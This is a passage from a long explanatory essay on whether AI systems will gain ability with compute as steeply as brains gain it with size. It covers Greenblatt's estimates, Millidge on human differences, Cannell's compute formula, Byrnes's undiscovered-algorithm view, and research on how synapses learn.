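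Greenblatt also considers that larger brains may have more synapses per unit of volume. If synapses, and hence compute, grow with the square of volume, the result is again 3 SD. For a case halfway between linear and square growth, he gives 5 SD, which appears to be a mistake. If synapses grow as volume to the power 1.5, a brain 12% larger has about 18.5% more synapses. A tenfold increase in synapses then takes 13.5 of these 12% increases in brain size, worth about 4 SD.

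The result depends as much on the correlation as on these assumptions. The table shows the same calculation with the pooled and sibling estimates of the correlation, keeping Greenblatt's 12%.

| IQ gain per SD of brain volume | Compute rises with volume | Compute rises with volume^1.5 | Compute rises with volume² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (Greenblatt) | 6.1 SD | 4.1 SD | 3.0 SD |
| 0.24 (Pietschnig and colleagues) | 4.9 SD | 3.3 SD | 2.4 SD |
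| 0.18 (Lee and colleagues, siblings) | 3.7 SD | 2.4 SD | 1.8 SD |

Greenblatt estimates that AI systems gain about 1.2 SD per tenfold increase in effective compute, though he says the error bars are huge. He bases this mainly on exams that people also take, converting each model's percentile among human candidates into SDs, so that a rise from the 50th percentile to the 84th counts as one SD. GPT-4 beat its predecessor GPT-3.5 by 0.5 SD on the SAT, a test for university applicants, by 1.2 SD on the law school admission test and by 1.9 SD on advanced school calculus. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5.

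The figure is similar for OpenAI's later reasoning models. On competitive programming and on a mathematics competition for school students, o1 did about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 did about 1 SD better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1. Greenblatt guesses that o1 also used about ten times the compute of o1-preview.

A newer measurement supports the same conclusion. The TrackingAI project gives chatbots IQ questions that it keeps offline, so the answers are less likely to be in their training data. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the first half of 2026, a gain of 2.3 SD. If effective compute grew about fifteenfold a year, as Greenblatt estimates, that is a little under 1 SD per tenfold increase in effective compute. But AI systems' abilities are much more uneven than people's, so a single score is a crude summary of their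 progress.

Much of the gap between 6 SD for brains and 1.2 SD for AI depends on the assumptions. The lowest figure in the table, 1.8 SD, is within the error bars of the AI estimate. The two estimates also measure slightly different things. Greenblatt's 1.2 SD assumes that developers use part of each tenfold gain to run three times as many copies of a system at 1.25 times the speed. Developers who put the whole gain into ability might see a larger improvement. Greenblatt lowers his main brain estimate to 4 or 5 SD because a brain ten times larger takes ten times the resources to run, whereas an AI system trained with ten times the compute takes only about three times the resources to run.

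The return on compute also varies with the task. During one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, rose from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to above the best with less than a threefold increase in compute. That would imply about 4 SD per tenfold increase. Greenblatt trusts this figure less, because comparing two moments in a single run can exaggerate progress. But AlphaGo Zero learned by backpropagation, so if the figure is roughly right, a system can have returns as steep as those Greenblatt infers for brains without sharing the brain's learning rule.

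### How far the human slope extends

A tenfold increase in brain size takes about 20 steps of 12% each, and normal human brain volumes span at most about six of them. The other 14 are extrapolation, and the data provide little evidence about the shape of the curve there. Greenblatt assumes that each 12% enlargement brings the same gain, whereas Nave and colleagues fitted a straight line, in which each extra cubic centimetre brings the same gain. For a brain 24% larger than average, the two assumptions predict gains of 0.57 and 0.60 SD, a difference too small for any existing study to detect. For a brain ten times larger, they predict 6 SD and more than 22 SD. Nave and colleagues also found that the relationship seemed weaker, or even absent, among people with the largest and smallest brains.

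Sex differences are another reason for caution, because men and women differ in brain size but not consistently in IQ. In the UK Biobank sample, men's brains were about 1.2 SD larger on average (calculated from the correlation of 0.62 between sex and volume). At 0.19 SD of ability per SD of volume, men should score about 3.5 IQ points higher, but the actual differences were small on every test. Nave and colleagues suggest that other features of the brain compensate, and mention that women have a thicker cortex. So even among humans, a difference in brain size does not bring the expected difference in ability when other features of the brain also differ.

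Greenblatt also points out that brain size is correlated with other advantages. Ageing shrinks the brain and lowers scores for separate reasons, and people with fewer harmful mutations may have brains that are both larger and better built. Enlarging a neural network adds size without these other advantages. The sibling studies control for part of this confounding, which is a reason to prefer their figure of 0.18 to Greenblatt's 0.3.

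IQ itself may not extend that far. Scores rank people against one another rather than measuring an amount of ability. A score of 150 does not mean one and a half times the ability of a score of 100, and the step from 100 to 115 need not be the same size as the step from 160 to 175. If scores follow the usual bell curve, only about eight people alive would be 6 SDs above average, too few to calibrate a test at that level.

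Greenblatt considers rank within a profession as an alternative scale. Each tenfold increase in compute might raise a system's rank, for example from 2,000th best to 100th. He thinks rank may predict progress better around the level of top humans, but that the progress it predicts above that level is too slow.

The slope can also be run downwards, to a brain a third of the human size, like a chimpanzee's. This is only arithmetic, not a measurement:

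ln 3 ÷ ln 1.12 ≈ 9.7 steps

9.7 × 0.3 SD ≈ 2.9 SD

That corresponds to an IQ of about 56. With the sibling correlation of 0.18, the deficit is only 1.7 SD, for an IQ of about 74. Many people with scores in this range hold conversations and learn a great deal from being told things, which chimpanzees do not. If the human slope also applies down to ape-sized brains, size alone explains only a small part of the gap between apes and people, and language, culture or altered wiring must explain the rest. If size explains the whole gap, the slope must be much steeper below the human range than within it, and such a variable slope is little guide to what happens above that range. Either way, a forecaster can't treat the two comparisons as evidence that intelligence increases with size at a single rate.

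### Why people differ so much

In *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asks why some people make major discoveries while others struggle with simple problems, even though their brains are too similar in size for neural scaling laws to predict such a gap. Millidge considers four explanations.

One is that a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability. As a learner approaches the lowest possible loss, each further improvement might make many more tasks solvable. In that case, scaling laws for loss would badly understate the value of scale around the human level.

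Another possibility is that differences in intelligence between people are tiny in absolute terms. IQ tests concentrate on the narrow range of problems that some people can solve and others can't. They leave out the many things almost everyone can do, such as recognising a chair, and the problems nobody can solve. Millidge thinks this is part of the answer, but he doubts it can explain a difference as useful as the ability to invent new technology.

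Millidge also suggests that the differences between people may have little to do with scale. Each person carries many slightly harmful mutations, which might add noise to the brain's signals. Noise would harm long chains of reasoning, where errors build up, more than quick tasks such as recognising objects. Noise would also explain why people with higher scores tend to react faster, since a noisy signal takes longer to read. On this view, a person with no such mutations would be more capable than anyone who has ever lived, and ordinary human performance understates what a brain of our size can do.

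His last explanation, which he considers unlikely, is that some people's brains have architectures with better scaling coefficients. Large differences in architecture should show up in brain scans and sort people into distinct groups, but test scores form a smooth bell curve. He favours a combination of harmful mutations and the steep gain in solvable tasks, with a small contribution from how tests select their questions.

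Readers of the essay proposed other causes. One argued that genes can affect what a person learns from. A child who enjoys mathematics will think about it in every spare moment, so their training data will differ from that of a child who prefers company. Millidge replied that general ability is at least partly independent of interest in any one subject.

The same reader compared people to networks trained with slightly different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each experience changes the connections. Millidge agreed that people were more likely to differ in such settings than in architecture, because settings can vary smoothly. Another commenter, a geneticist and neuroscientist, suggested that small differences in how quickly synapses recover for reuse might work like differences in processor speed, in which case all brains could run nearly the same model on hardware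 of varying quality.

The genetic evidence favours explanations of this sort. If 38% of the sites linked to intelligence affect brain volume in the opposite direction, much of the difference between people's scores must come from something other than brain size. The wide range of human ability is therefore poor evidence that intelligence rises steeply with brain size. One commenter also argued that the effect of size might be clearer between species because averaging over a whole species cancels out many of the individual defects that obscure it among people.

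### Whether AI will approach the human curve

Greenblatt expects AI's returns to move closer to those he infers from the human brain as AI progresses, at least once systems are well beyond human level. The brain comparison raises his best guess, but he gives it limited weight. He expects the first year after AI systems fully automate AI research to bring the equivalent of about six tenfold increases in effective compute. That would add about 7 SD of ability if each tenfold increase added 1.2 SD, and 18 SD if each added 3.

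Greenblatt's expectation assumes that the human slope is mainly a return on size, that it continues far outside the measured range, and that whatever produces it will also operate in AI systems. He does not explain what would cause the change. If steep returns come from the density of solvable tasks near the human level, as Millidge suggests, any learner that reached that level might show them, whatever its learning rule. However, OpenAI's models gained only about 1 SD per tenfold increase while passing through much of the human range on several tests. If the steep returns come from the brain's algorithm, AI systems would need to acquire that algorithm or an equivalent, and enlarging existing networks would not be enough. If the human slope comes largely from health and mutations, there is no steeper return on size for AI to approach.

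## Which similarities to the brain have been proposed as sufficient?

People who expect artificial networks to scale like brains disagree about what the two need to have in common. Some think any flexible learner would scale this way with enough computation. Others think a network would need the brain's own learning algorithm, or even its wiring and early experience.

The neuroscientist David Marr argued that a full account of any information-processing system has three levels. The problem level covers what the system works out, the algorithm level covers the steps it follows and how it represents information, and the hardware level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, a shopkeeper and a cash register solve the same problem when they add up a bill, but they use different algorithms and run on different hardware. The shopkeeper adds one column of digits at a time,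 while the register adds binary numbers.

Each proposed similarity to the brain belongs mainly to one or two of these levels. The table lists them in order, from those that many learning systems have to those that almost none have.

| Criterion | What a system needs in order to meet it | Marr's level |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible learner with enough compute | It can learn almost any pattern, wastes little computation, and gets as much training compute as a brain | Problem |
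| Shared objective | Its learning improves the same quantity as the brain's, such as the accuracy of its predictions | Problem |
| Gradient-like credit assignment | Its connections change, on average, in a direction that reduces error | Algorithm |
| Local learning rule | Each connection changes using only signals available at that connection | Algorithm, within limits set by hardware |
| Brain-like architecture and cells | It has the brain's main parts, wiring and types of cell | Algorithm and hardware |
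| Brain-like experience | It learns continually from one stream of events, which its own actions help to shape | Closest to problem |

Experience fits poorly into Marr's scheme because it concerns a system's history rather than how the system works. It is closest to the problem level, since the data determine what there is to learn. The order is also approximate. For example, a robot that learned continually from its own movements would have brain-like experience, but it might still use backpropagation rather than a local learning rule.

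### What each criterion implies about scaling

If the loosest criterion is sufficient, design hardly matters. The obvious test is to plot ability against training compute. If so, brains and very different artificial networks should fall close to a single curve. Large language models are good candidates for meeting the criterion, since they can learn almost any pattern in text and the largest use as much training compute as some estimates for a human lifetime. But they read far more words than any person, have no body, and mostly stop learning when their training ends.

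A shared objective is harder to check, because engineers choose a machine's objective but neuroscientists have to infer the brain's. Many suspect that the brain predicts what it will sense next. One test is whether activity in the brain's language areas rises when a word is unexpected. Sharing that objective is not sufficient, though. If it were, learners of any design that shared it should improve at the same rate as they grow. A simple phone keyboard predicts the next word from a table of how often each word has followed the previous two. Its objective is much like a language model's, but nobody expects it to become able to reason if its table is made larger.

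To test for gradient-like credit assignment, researchers can measure the angle between the changes a learning rule makes and the changes that would reduce the error fastest. In the four-connection network from the first section, backpropagation changed the two input connections in the ratio 0.24 to 0.60, and a simple local rule changed them in the ratio 0.5 to 0.2. Drawn as arrows on a graph, these changes are about 46 degrees apart. A small step at any angle below 90 degrees reduces the error, so the local rule happens to help. If the right answer were 0, backpropagation would reverse its arrow but the local rule would not. The angle would then be about 134 degrees, and the local rule's changes to these connections would increase the error.

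If this criterion is sufficient, a learning rule that only roughly follows the gradient should learn less efficiently but have the same scaling exponent, provided the angle between its updates and the gradient does not widen as networks grow. A text-to-image model trained by exact backpropagation also meets the criterion, because its angle is zero, though nobody would call it a model of the brain.

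Checking for a local learning rule is more direct. A researcher lists every quantity that a connection's update uses and asks whether each is available at that connection. If brains scale as they do because their rule is local, networks that learn by backpropagation should not scale like brains at any size. However, locality alone is not enough. The Hopfield network, a simple model of memory from 1982, strengthens the connections between units that are active together, which is a local rule. Doubling its units only doubles the number of patterns it can store, and it learns only to recall them.

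The test for architecture and cells is to remove one brain-like feature at a time from a working network and train the reduced network at several sizes. If a feature causes brain-like scaling, the network without it should fall further behind the full network as both grow. A system can also meet this criterion of similarity without benefiting from it. A detailed simulation of a patch of cortex could have realistic cells and wiring, but it would learn nothing at any size if its connections never changed.

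Researchers can test whether brain-like experience is sufficient by doing the reverse, keeping the network the same and changing the experience it learns from. One copy might train on a fixed collection of text and another on events that follow from its own actions. If brain-like experience is sufficient, the second copy should gain from size as brains do, whatever its learning rule. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a house as it moves around learns continually and actively, but a bigger one would only be able to clean bigger houses, which suggests that this kind of experience is not sufficient.

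Brain-like experience might also limit how much a system can gain from combining what parallel copies have learned, as machine learning engineers routinely do. In a discussion below *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes asked whether ten copies of an eight-year-old's brain could each spend an hour on a different activity and then merge everything they had learned. Byrnes thinks a brain-like learner could do this to some extent, but would still have to learn some things in order, such as multiplication before exponentiation. Such a learner might therefore gain less from extra hardware than present networks do.

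### Sufficient but not necessary

A condition is sufficient if it guarantees a result, and necessary if the result cannot happen without it. Rain is sufficient to wet a lawn but not necessary, because a sprinkler can also wet it.

An exact copy of a human brain, raised like a human child, would behave like a human brain. If engineers could enlarge it the way evolution enlarged the brains of our ancestors, it would presumably gain ability in the same way. Complete resemblance is therefore sufficient, but it includes many things that probably don't matter, such as the exact layout of the blood vessels. A much shorter list of similarities might also be sufficient.

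A network that fails a strict criterion may still scale like a brain. The human brain shows that its own learning algorithm, with the right body and upbringing, is enough to produce science and engineering, but it does not show that every other algorithm would fall short. Many systems meet a loose criterion, so it is easier to find one that meets it but scales badly. The keyboard, the Hopfield network, the frozen simulation and the vacuum cleaner each meet a different criterion but scale badly, so none of those four criteria is sufficient alone, though some combination of them could be.

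A long list of similarities to the brain would not show that a network should scale like one, because a similarity matters only if it involves whatever causes the scaling. If the brain had ten main features and only one caused its scaling, a network that shared just that one could scale more like the brain than a network that shared the other nine. A close match between activity patterns in a network and a brain is not enough either, since it may reflect features that have no effect on scaling. To find the features that matter, researchers need to change them one at a time and see whether the scaling curve changes.

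### The loose view: ability follows compute

In 2022, Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, proposed that the ability of the best brains and artificial networks is proportional to

P = C × T

where C is the number of operations in each training step and T is the number of steps. P is therefore the total compute that a system uses while it learns. Cannell limits the claim to networks that are sufficiently flexible and efficient, and that can store an amount of information roughly in proportion to the amount they receive.

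He ignores most other differences because he expects competition to have made both brains and AI systems reasonably efficient. Animals whose brains waste energy tend to die out, and AI systems that waste money tend to lose out to cheaper ones. He also thinks that brains and artificial networks both approximate Bayesian learning, an ideal procedure in which a learner revises its beliefs exactly as far as the evidence justifies. If two systems approximate the same ideal with similar efficiency, they differ mainly in how much computation they do.

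Cannell estimated P for animals by multiplying the number of synapses by 100 operations a second and by the time the animal takes to mature. A honey bee has about 10^9 synapses and matures in about 10^6 seconds, so

P = 10^9 × 100 × 10^6 = 10^17.

These are some of his estimates, which he considers accurate to roughly a factor of ten:

| System | P (operations) |
|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^19 |
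| AlphaGo, the first program to play Go at a professional level | 5 × 10^20 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human language areas | 10^24 |
| Whole human brain | 10^25 |

Cannell argues that humans surpassed other animals because a large brain and a long childhood took them past the threshold for passing on knowledge reliably. He sees no need for a new brain design, and he expects artificial networks to reach human ability once they have similar training compute and reasonably good algorithms.

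### Testing the comparison with a human brain

Cannell's figure for a person starts from about 2 × 10^14 synapses. Each carries about one signal a second on average, which gives roughly 10^14 operations a second. An artificial network usually computes every connection at every step, including the inactive ones, so Cannell assumes it would need about 10^16 operations a second to match. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, and

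P = 10^16 × 10^9 = 10^25.

*Foom & Doom 1* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. That is twice Cannell's figure for a whole human brain. Developers rarely publish the compute used to train their newest models, but a 2026 system with ten times GPT-4's compute would have 20 times the brain's. If ability were proportional to P, such a system would be far ahead of any person at almost everything.

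The abilities of 2026 systems only partly fit that prediction. The best chatbots score about 125 on offline IQ questions, which would put a person in roughly the top 5%, but they do badly at some tasks that this score doesn't reflect.

The comparison worked better for language, which is a good result for a formula that ignores how a system learns. Cannell assigned a tenth of the brain to language, which gives a P of 10^24, and expected machines to reach human level in language between about 2021 and 2027. GPT-4 used twenty times that much compute, and the best models of 2026 write and translate at least as well as most people.

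However, the brain's compute is uncertain enough to change how well the formula appears to hold. Byrnes's lifetime-anchor essay uses 10^24 for a human lifetime. A commenter on the essay argued that a synapse needs only one simple operation per signal, which would make the total 10^23. GPT-3 had three times that much compute in 2020 and was still far below human general ability. The formula therefore looks badly wrong under the lowest estimate, but under Cannell's own it looks roughly right for language and too optimistic for general ability.

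Cannell would not accept that GPT-4 refutes him, because he treats compute as a limit on ability rather than a guarantee of it, and allows that new algorithms may be needed as well as scale. His forecast is also still open, since he expected AI to match human ability between 2026 and 2032 and put the chance of general human-level AI by 2032 at 75%.

The animal comparisons are weaker evidence for the formula than they look. P rises by a factor of 10^14 between a roundworm and a person, and many measures would rank the animals correctly over such a range. Cannell's estimates of each brain's information capacity rank his six whole brains in the same order as P does, so we can't tell from those six cases whether ability depends on compute, on size alone, or on something else that grows with both.

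The pilot whale is a better test, because its size and its apparent ability point in different directions. Cannell gives it 37 billion cortical neurons, compared with 15 billion in a person, but notes that it reaches maturity about 50% faster. If its neurons have as many synapses as ours and it learns for only half as long, its P is

(37 ÷ 15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.2

times a person's. The formula then makes the whale slightly more capable than a human. Cannell adds that the open ocean offers little to learn from and few chances to use tools. That may be true, but the quality of experience does not appear in P = C × T, so the explanation brings in a second criterion.

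### Does "sufficiently efficient" assume the answer?

Cannell's claim risks being circular. Whenever a network has plenty of compute but disappointing ability, someone can say it was not efficient enough. Unless efficiency is measured independently of ability, no result could count against the formula.

His condition about data is of limited help, because a badly designed network can also be given the right amount of data. GPT-3 met the condition, since it could store about 3 × 10^12 bits and received about 5 × 10^12, and anyone could have checked this before testing the model. Competition is a reason to expect successful systems to be efficient compared with their rivals, but they and their rivals could all still be far from the best possible design.

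A network's design affects how its performance changes with scale. *Foom & Doom 1* cites a 2020 comparison of transformers, the design behind most current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Both are flexible and learn by backpropagation, but their scaling curves differed. So neither enough compute nor gradient-based credit assignment determines the curve by itself.

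A commenter on the same essay offered evidence in Cannell's favour. Several newer designs, including Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well as transformers. The commenter took this as a sign that differences between designs matter little once a design is good enough, and that most further gains come from scale. Another reader replied that all these designs might share a limit of the whole approach. If so, they could perform similarly and still be much less efficient than a brain.

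To make the claim testable, researchers would have to decide in advance which designs count as efficient, perhaps from their small-scale results. They could then check whether compute alone predicted how those designs performed at large scale. Cannell chose most of his examples before calculating their compute, but he ranked their abilities by judgement and later added a Minecraft-playing system after a reader's comment. His formula is a useful rough guide to which abilities are within reach at a given level of compute, but it is poor evidence that an artificial network will gain as much from further growth as a brain would.

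### The strict view: an undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes agrees with Cannell that a general learning algorithm explains most of human intelligence. But he thinks this algorithm differs fundamentally from the one in large language models, and that nobody has found it yet. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and locates it mainly in the cortex.

Byrnes gives several reasons to think the algorithm is fairly simple. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with around six layers, and he believes it starts out more or less random and learns almost everything it does. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in the human genome, which is small. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people used a single brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which helped anyone survive on the African savannah.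 He concludes that they did so with a general ability to work things out, rather than separate inherited skills.

As evidence that the algorithm is still unknown, Byrnes cites the dozens of contradictory theories researchers have proposed about what the layers of the cortex do. Some come with computer simulations, but he considers these toy models without practical use. If one of the theories were correct and complete, he argues, engineers could turn it into a system that learned language, science and business as people do.

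He also argues that language models, unlike people, get nearly all of their power from imitating human writing, which brings quick progress up to the level of existing knowledge and much less beyond it. Children can go beyond what they are exposed to. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created a new sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes says that a language model trained without any grammatical language would never do this.

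One reader challenged that example with a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which artificial agents started from random connections and developed a simple shared language. Byrnes replied that those agents did not learn by imitation and had almost nothing in common with language models. Given that reply, his point about imitation still stands, but the experiment also shows that artificial networks can invent a simple language without the brain's algorithm.

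### Why the missing algorithm might need little compute

Byrnes made the argument about compute in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He reasons from assumptions that he says he does not exactly believe. The main ones are that human intelligence comes from a special learning algorithm, that this algorithm is very different from deep learning, and that people will eventually understand it.

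The essay responds to a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. One of Cotra's estimates starts with the compute needed to simulate a brain from birth to age 30:

10^15 operations a second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations.

In 2019, that much compute would have cost about $10 million. Cotra then multiplied the compute estimate by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because artificial devices tend to be less efficient than natural ones and partly because many AI systems need more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. She gave this approach a weight of only 5% in her forecast because, if it were right, companies could already have afforded to build such a system, but none had.

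Byrnes argues that these objections fail under his assumptions. Companies could not have used an algorithm that nobody knew. A system that learned as a brain does should also need about as much data as a brain, however much deep learning needs. The figure of 10^15 already allows for the inefficiency of computers, because it is an estimate of what a computer would need to imitate the brain. Multiplying it by 1,000 would count that inefficiency twice.

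He then argues that the true requirement would be lower than 10^24, because engineers who understood the algorithm would not need to simulate neurons. For example, some animals produce rhythmic movements with small circuits in which a wave of activity circulates. Imitating such a circuit might mean simulating 30 neurons and all their connections, but a programmer who knew its purpose could replace it with one line of code that calculates a sine wave. In Marr's terms, the programmer would solve the same problem with a simpler algorithm that suits the computer's hardware.

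In the 2025 essay, Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system could reach human level with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022. With GPT-4 as the example, that is 2 × 10^22 operations, or about a fiftieth of the lifetime estimate. Cannell gives the same figure for a raven. The two writers differ by a factor of 500 on how much compute human ability requires, even though both believe that one general algorithm accounts for most of that ability.

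Byrnes also guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive brain-like system from one that far surpassed people. In July 2026, he added a response to the argument that language models have needed a long series of improvements to become efficient. He considers that history somewhat misleading, and attributes whatever is true in it to the models' dependence on large amounts of data and compute, which he does not expect a brain-like system to share.

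Even if Byrnes is right about the compute, his argument does not establish how steeply a brain-like system would improve with size. A better offset alone could let a system reach human ability with a thousandth of the compute. Byrnes says engineers could add more neurons and run them faster, but he does not estimate how much ability each increase in size would add. His view is a reason to doubt that language models will scale like brains, but it is weaker evidence about what brain-like scaling would look like.

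### Objections to the strict view

One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that the brain is messier than a language model, so it is inconsistent to cite the brain as evidence that intelligence has a simple core. Byrnes answers that much of the mess has nothing to do with intelligence. For example, the brain has to specify which muscles contract during vomiting, and engineers could leave that out. Ryan Greenblatt replied to the post that simplicity would not make the algorithm quick to perfect. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but reaching today's models took years of research.

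Another objection concerned memory. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so a system with one connection per synapse and one byte per connection would need 100 terabytes. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes. Even at two bits per connection, which the commenter doubted would be enough for training, the card could hold only 128 billion connections, and each would have to replace about 780 synapses. Byrnes's sine wave example shows how one calculation could replace many synapses, but nobody knows whether most of the cortex allows similar savings.

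Greenblatt's main objection is that weaker versions would come first. He expects someone to build a less efficient version that needs a large data centre, and probably to combine it with language models, before anyone could train a superhuman system on one card. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with little computing power would go from an unimpressive system to a superhuman one in under two weeks.

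This disagreement is partly about whether partial similarity brings partial benefits. One commenter argued that evolution improves brains in small steps, so each part of the algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. The commenter suggested that the algorithm might consist of 20 innovations, and that a machine with ten of them might already gain more from size than present networks do. Another reader pointed out that engineers may not copy the parts in the order they evolved. If you copy a steam engine piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece. Byrnes is closer to the second view. He accepts that early versions would work badly, and thinks they would do nothing that language models can't until the algorithm was almost complete.

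Others questioned whether the cortex uses an unfamiliar algorithm. Biological networks cannot carry out backpropagation in the form engineers use, so a familiar method might look different in living tissue. One commenter cited Beren Millidge's view that machine learning researchers have already discovered much about how the cortex works. This is a serious problem for Byrnes's argument, because neuroscientists could fail to understand the cortex even if it worked like an artificial network. The failure of existing simulations is also hard to interpret. A human brain needs years of experience before it can reason well, and another reader noted that nobody has given these simulations anything comparable. Byrnes replied that he was extremely confident that no training would enable such basic models to invent science.

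The most consequential objection came from a commenter who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions and learn from rewards. The commenter thought that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, which is to build a predictive model of the world. On that view, language models fall short of people mainly because they lack equivalents of the structures below the cortex. Human-level AI would then be a language model with some additional parts and would not need a new learning algorithm.

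Elsewhere in the discussion, Byrnes argued that these other parts are either irrelevant to language models or already familiar to AI researchers, who use them where they help. Comparisons with other animals do not settle the question, because chimpanzees also have a cortex and basal ganglia. The commenter could be right that human-level ability requires both, but having them does not explain why people are so much more capable than chimpanzees.

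If the commenter is right, language models differ from the brain in architecture but may already share the part of its learning that gains most from size. Making them larger would then keep improving their predictions about the world, but it would not give them the machinery for choosing actions and learning from the results.

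## What is known about how the brain learns?

No one knows how the cortex learns, which makes it harder to judge whether it works like a language model. Neuroscientists have measured several ways in which experience strengthens or weakens synapses, and they can now watch single synapses in a mouse while it learns a task. None of these mechanisms is backpropagation as engineers program it, but some recent results look more like backpropagation than many neuroscientists expected.

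### Why neurons cannot run backpropagation as programmed

A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites. If the combined effect of these signals is strong enough, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along its output fibre to other neurons. Synapses pass signals mainly in one direction, but backpropagation also needs information to travel the other way.

In the four-connection network from the first section, backpropagation used the strengths of the later connections, 0.4 and 1.0, to set the changes to the input connections. A program reads those strengths from memory, but a brain would need separate feedback fibres whose synapses had the same strengths. After one learning step the forward strengths become 0.43 and 1.012, so the feedback synapses would have to change by the same amounts, and it is unclear what would keep them matched.

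The copies may not need to be exact. If both feedback synapses had a strength of 0.5, the two input connections would change by equal amounts instead of in the ratio 0.24 to 0.60. This change would be about 23 degrees away from the best direction, so it would still reduce the error.

Timing is another obstacle to backpropagation in the brain. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) points out that backpropagation needs repeated forward and backward passes and synchronised updates to a great many connections. A computer stores every unit's activity during the forward pass, because each update multiplies an error by that earlier activity. In the brain, new sights and sounds arrive while feedback about the last ones is still travelling, so each synapse would need some record of its input's recent activity. If the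 same neurons carried both the activity and the errors, the errors would also disturb the activity.

Errors can also be negative, but a neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes. Montanari and colleagues add that a cortical neuron either excites the neurons it connects to or inhibits them, but not both. A connection in an artificial network can switch from positive to negative during training.

Some early models avoided part of the problem. Scientific American's *As Machines Get Smarter, Evidence Grows that They Learn Like Us* describes one, the Boltzmann machine, which Geoffrey Hinton and Terry Sejnowski invented in 1983. It strengthens the connection between two units if they fire together more often when the network receives data than when it runs without input. This rule needs no copies of other connections, but it does need both phases. In 1995 Hinton and colleagues proposed that sleep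 provides the phase without input. Giulio Tononi later found that genes involved in synaptic growth are more active by day and genes involved in pruning synapses are more active during sleep. This fits the proposal, but it would also fit many other learning rules that prune synapses during sleep.

All these objections concern the procedure engineers use. A brain could still make roughly the same changes with a different procedure, so researchers have to measure what changes a synapse.

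### What changes a synapse, and how quickly

In 1949, the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that a synapse strengthens when the neurons it connects are active together. Later experiments showed that the order of their spikes often matters. In the most familiar pattern, a synapse strengthens if its input arrives up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens if the input arrives shortly afterwards. This local learning rule, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, favours inputs that may have helped make the neuron fire.

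*Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* notes that the evidence for lasting changes of this kind comes mainly from slices of brain tissue stimulated repeatedly in a precise pattern. Activity in a living brain is much more variable. Hebbian learning is also unstable by itself, because a stronger synapse makes the neuron more likely to fire, which strengthens the synapse again. Some other process must stabilize it. In slices of rat visual cortex, synapses not involved in the spike pairing also changed, and these changes may be part of that process.

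Neither Hebb's rule nor spike timing depends on whether the animal succeeded. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and noradrenaline that reach large groups of neurons at once, can add that information. In the usual account, activity leaves a temporary trace at a synapse, and the synapse changes only if a neuromodulator arrives before the trace fades. In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues found that in slices of mouse striatum (the main input region of the basal ganglia), dopamine enlarged recently active synapses only if it arrived between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after the input.

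A signal that reaches every neuron can't show which ones contributed to a reward. If a thousand neurons vary their activity at random and a reward follows, all of them receive the same dopamine, although perhaps only a few helped. Learning by this method alone would probably get harder as more neurons shared the signal, so it is unlikely to explain why larger brains are more capable.

A single event can be enough to change a synapse in the hippocampus, which stores memories of places and events. Hippocampal place cells fire when the animal is in a particular spot. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes how inputs from these cells strengthen when the receiving neuron produces one plateau potential, a prolonged electrical event in its outer dendrites. The input can arrive seconds before or after the plateau, and the two neurons don't need to fire together. Neuroscientists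 call this behavioural-timescale plasticity.

Plateaus tend to occur in new surroundings, or at places that matter to the animal's task, so they may act as a teaching signal. Learning from plateaus is very different from the usual training of an artificial network, which makes many small changes so that each new example does not overwrite what the network has already learned.

### Teaching signals in the dendrites

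The pyramidal neuron, the main type of neuron in the cortex, has two sets of dendrites. Basal dendrites branch out near the cell body, and apical dendrites reach towards the surface of the brain and end in a tuft. *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites* notes that the tufts receive signals from many other cortical areas, and that in deep-layer neurons these signals can set off electrical events that affect plasticity. A neuron might therefore receive ordinary input through its basal dendrites and feedback about errors through its apical dendrites, without needing a separate phase for each.

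*Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* presents a working model in which each neuron calculates its error in a dendrite, as the difference between excitation from higher layers and inhibition from neighbouring cells. The model shows that such a circuit could assign credit across several layers, but it does not show that the cortex contains one.

Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT looked in mice for teaching signals tailored to individual neurons. Nobody knows how a given neuron contributes to an ordinary skill, so nobody can tell which feedback it should receive. The researchers therefore created a skill in which they chose each neuron's role, as MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* explains. They connected eight to ten neurons to a visual display through a brain-computer interface. A mouse earned a sugary reward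 when some of these neurons became more active and the others less active. The mice learned to do this within a week.

The researchers recorded from the neurons' dendrites and cell bodies throughout. Neurons that had to become more active and neurons that had to become less active received opposite signals at their dendrites. When the team inhibited these dendritic signals, the mice failed to learn.

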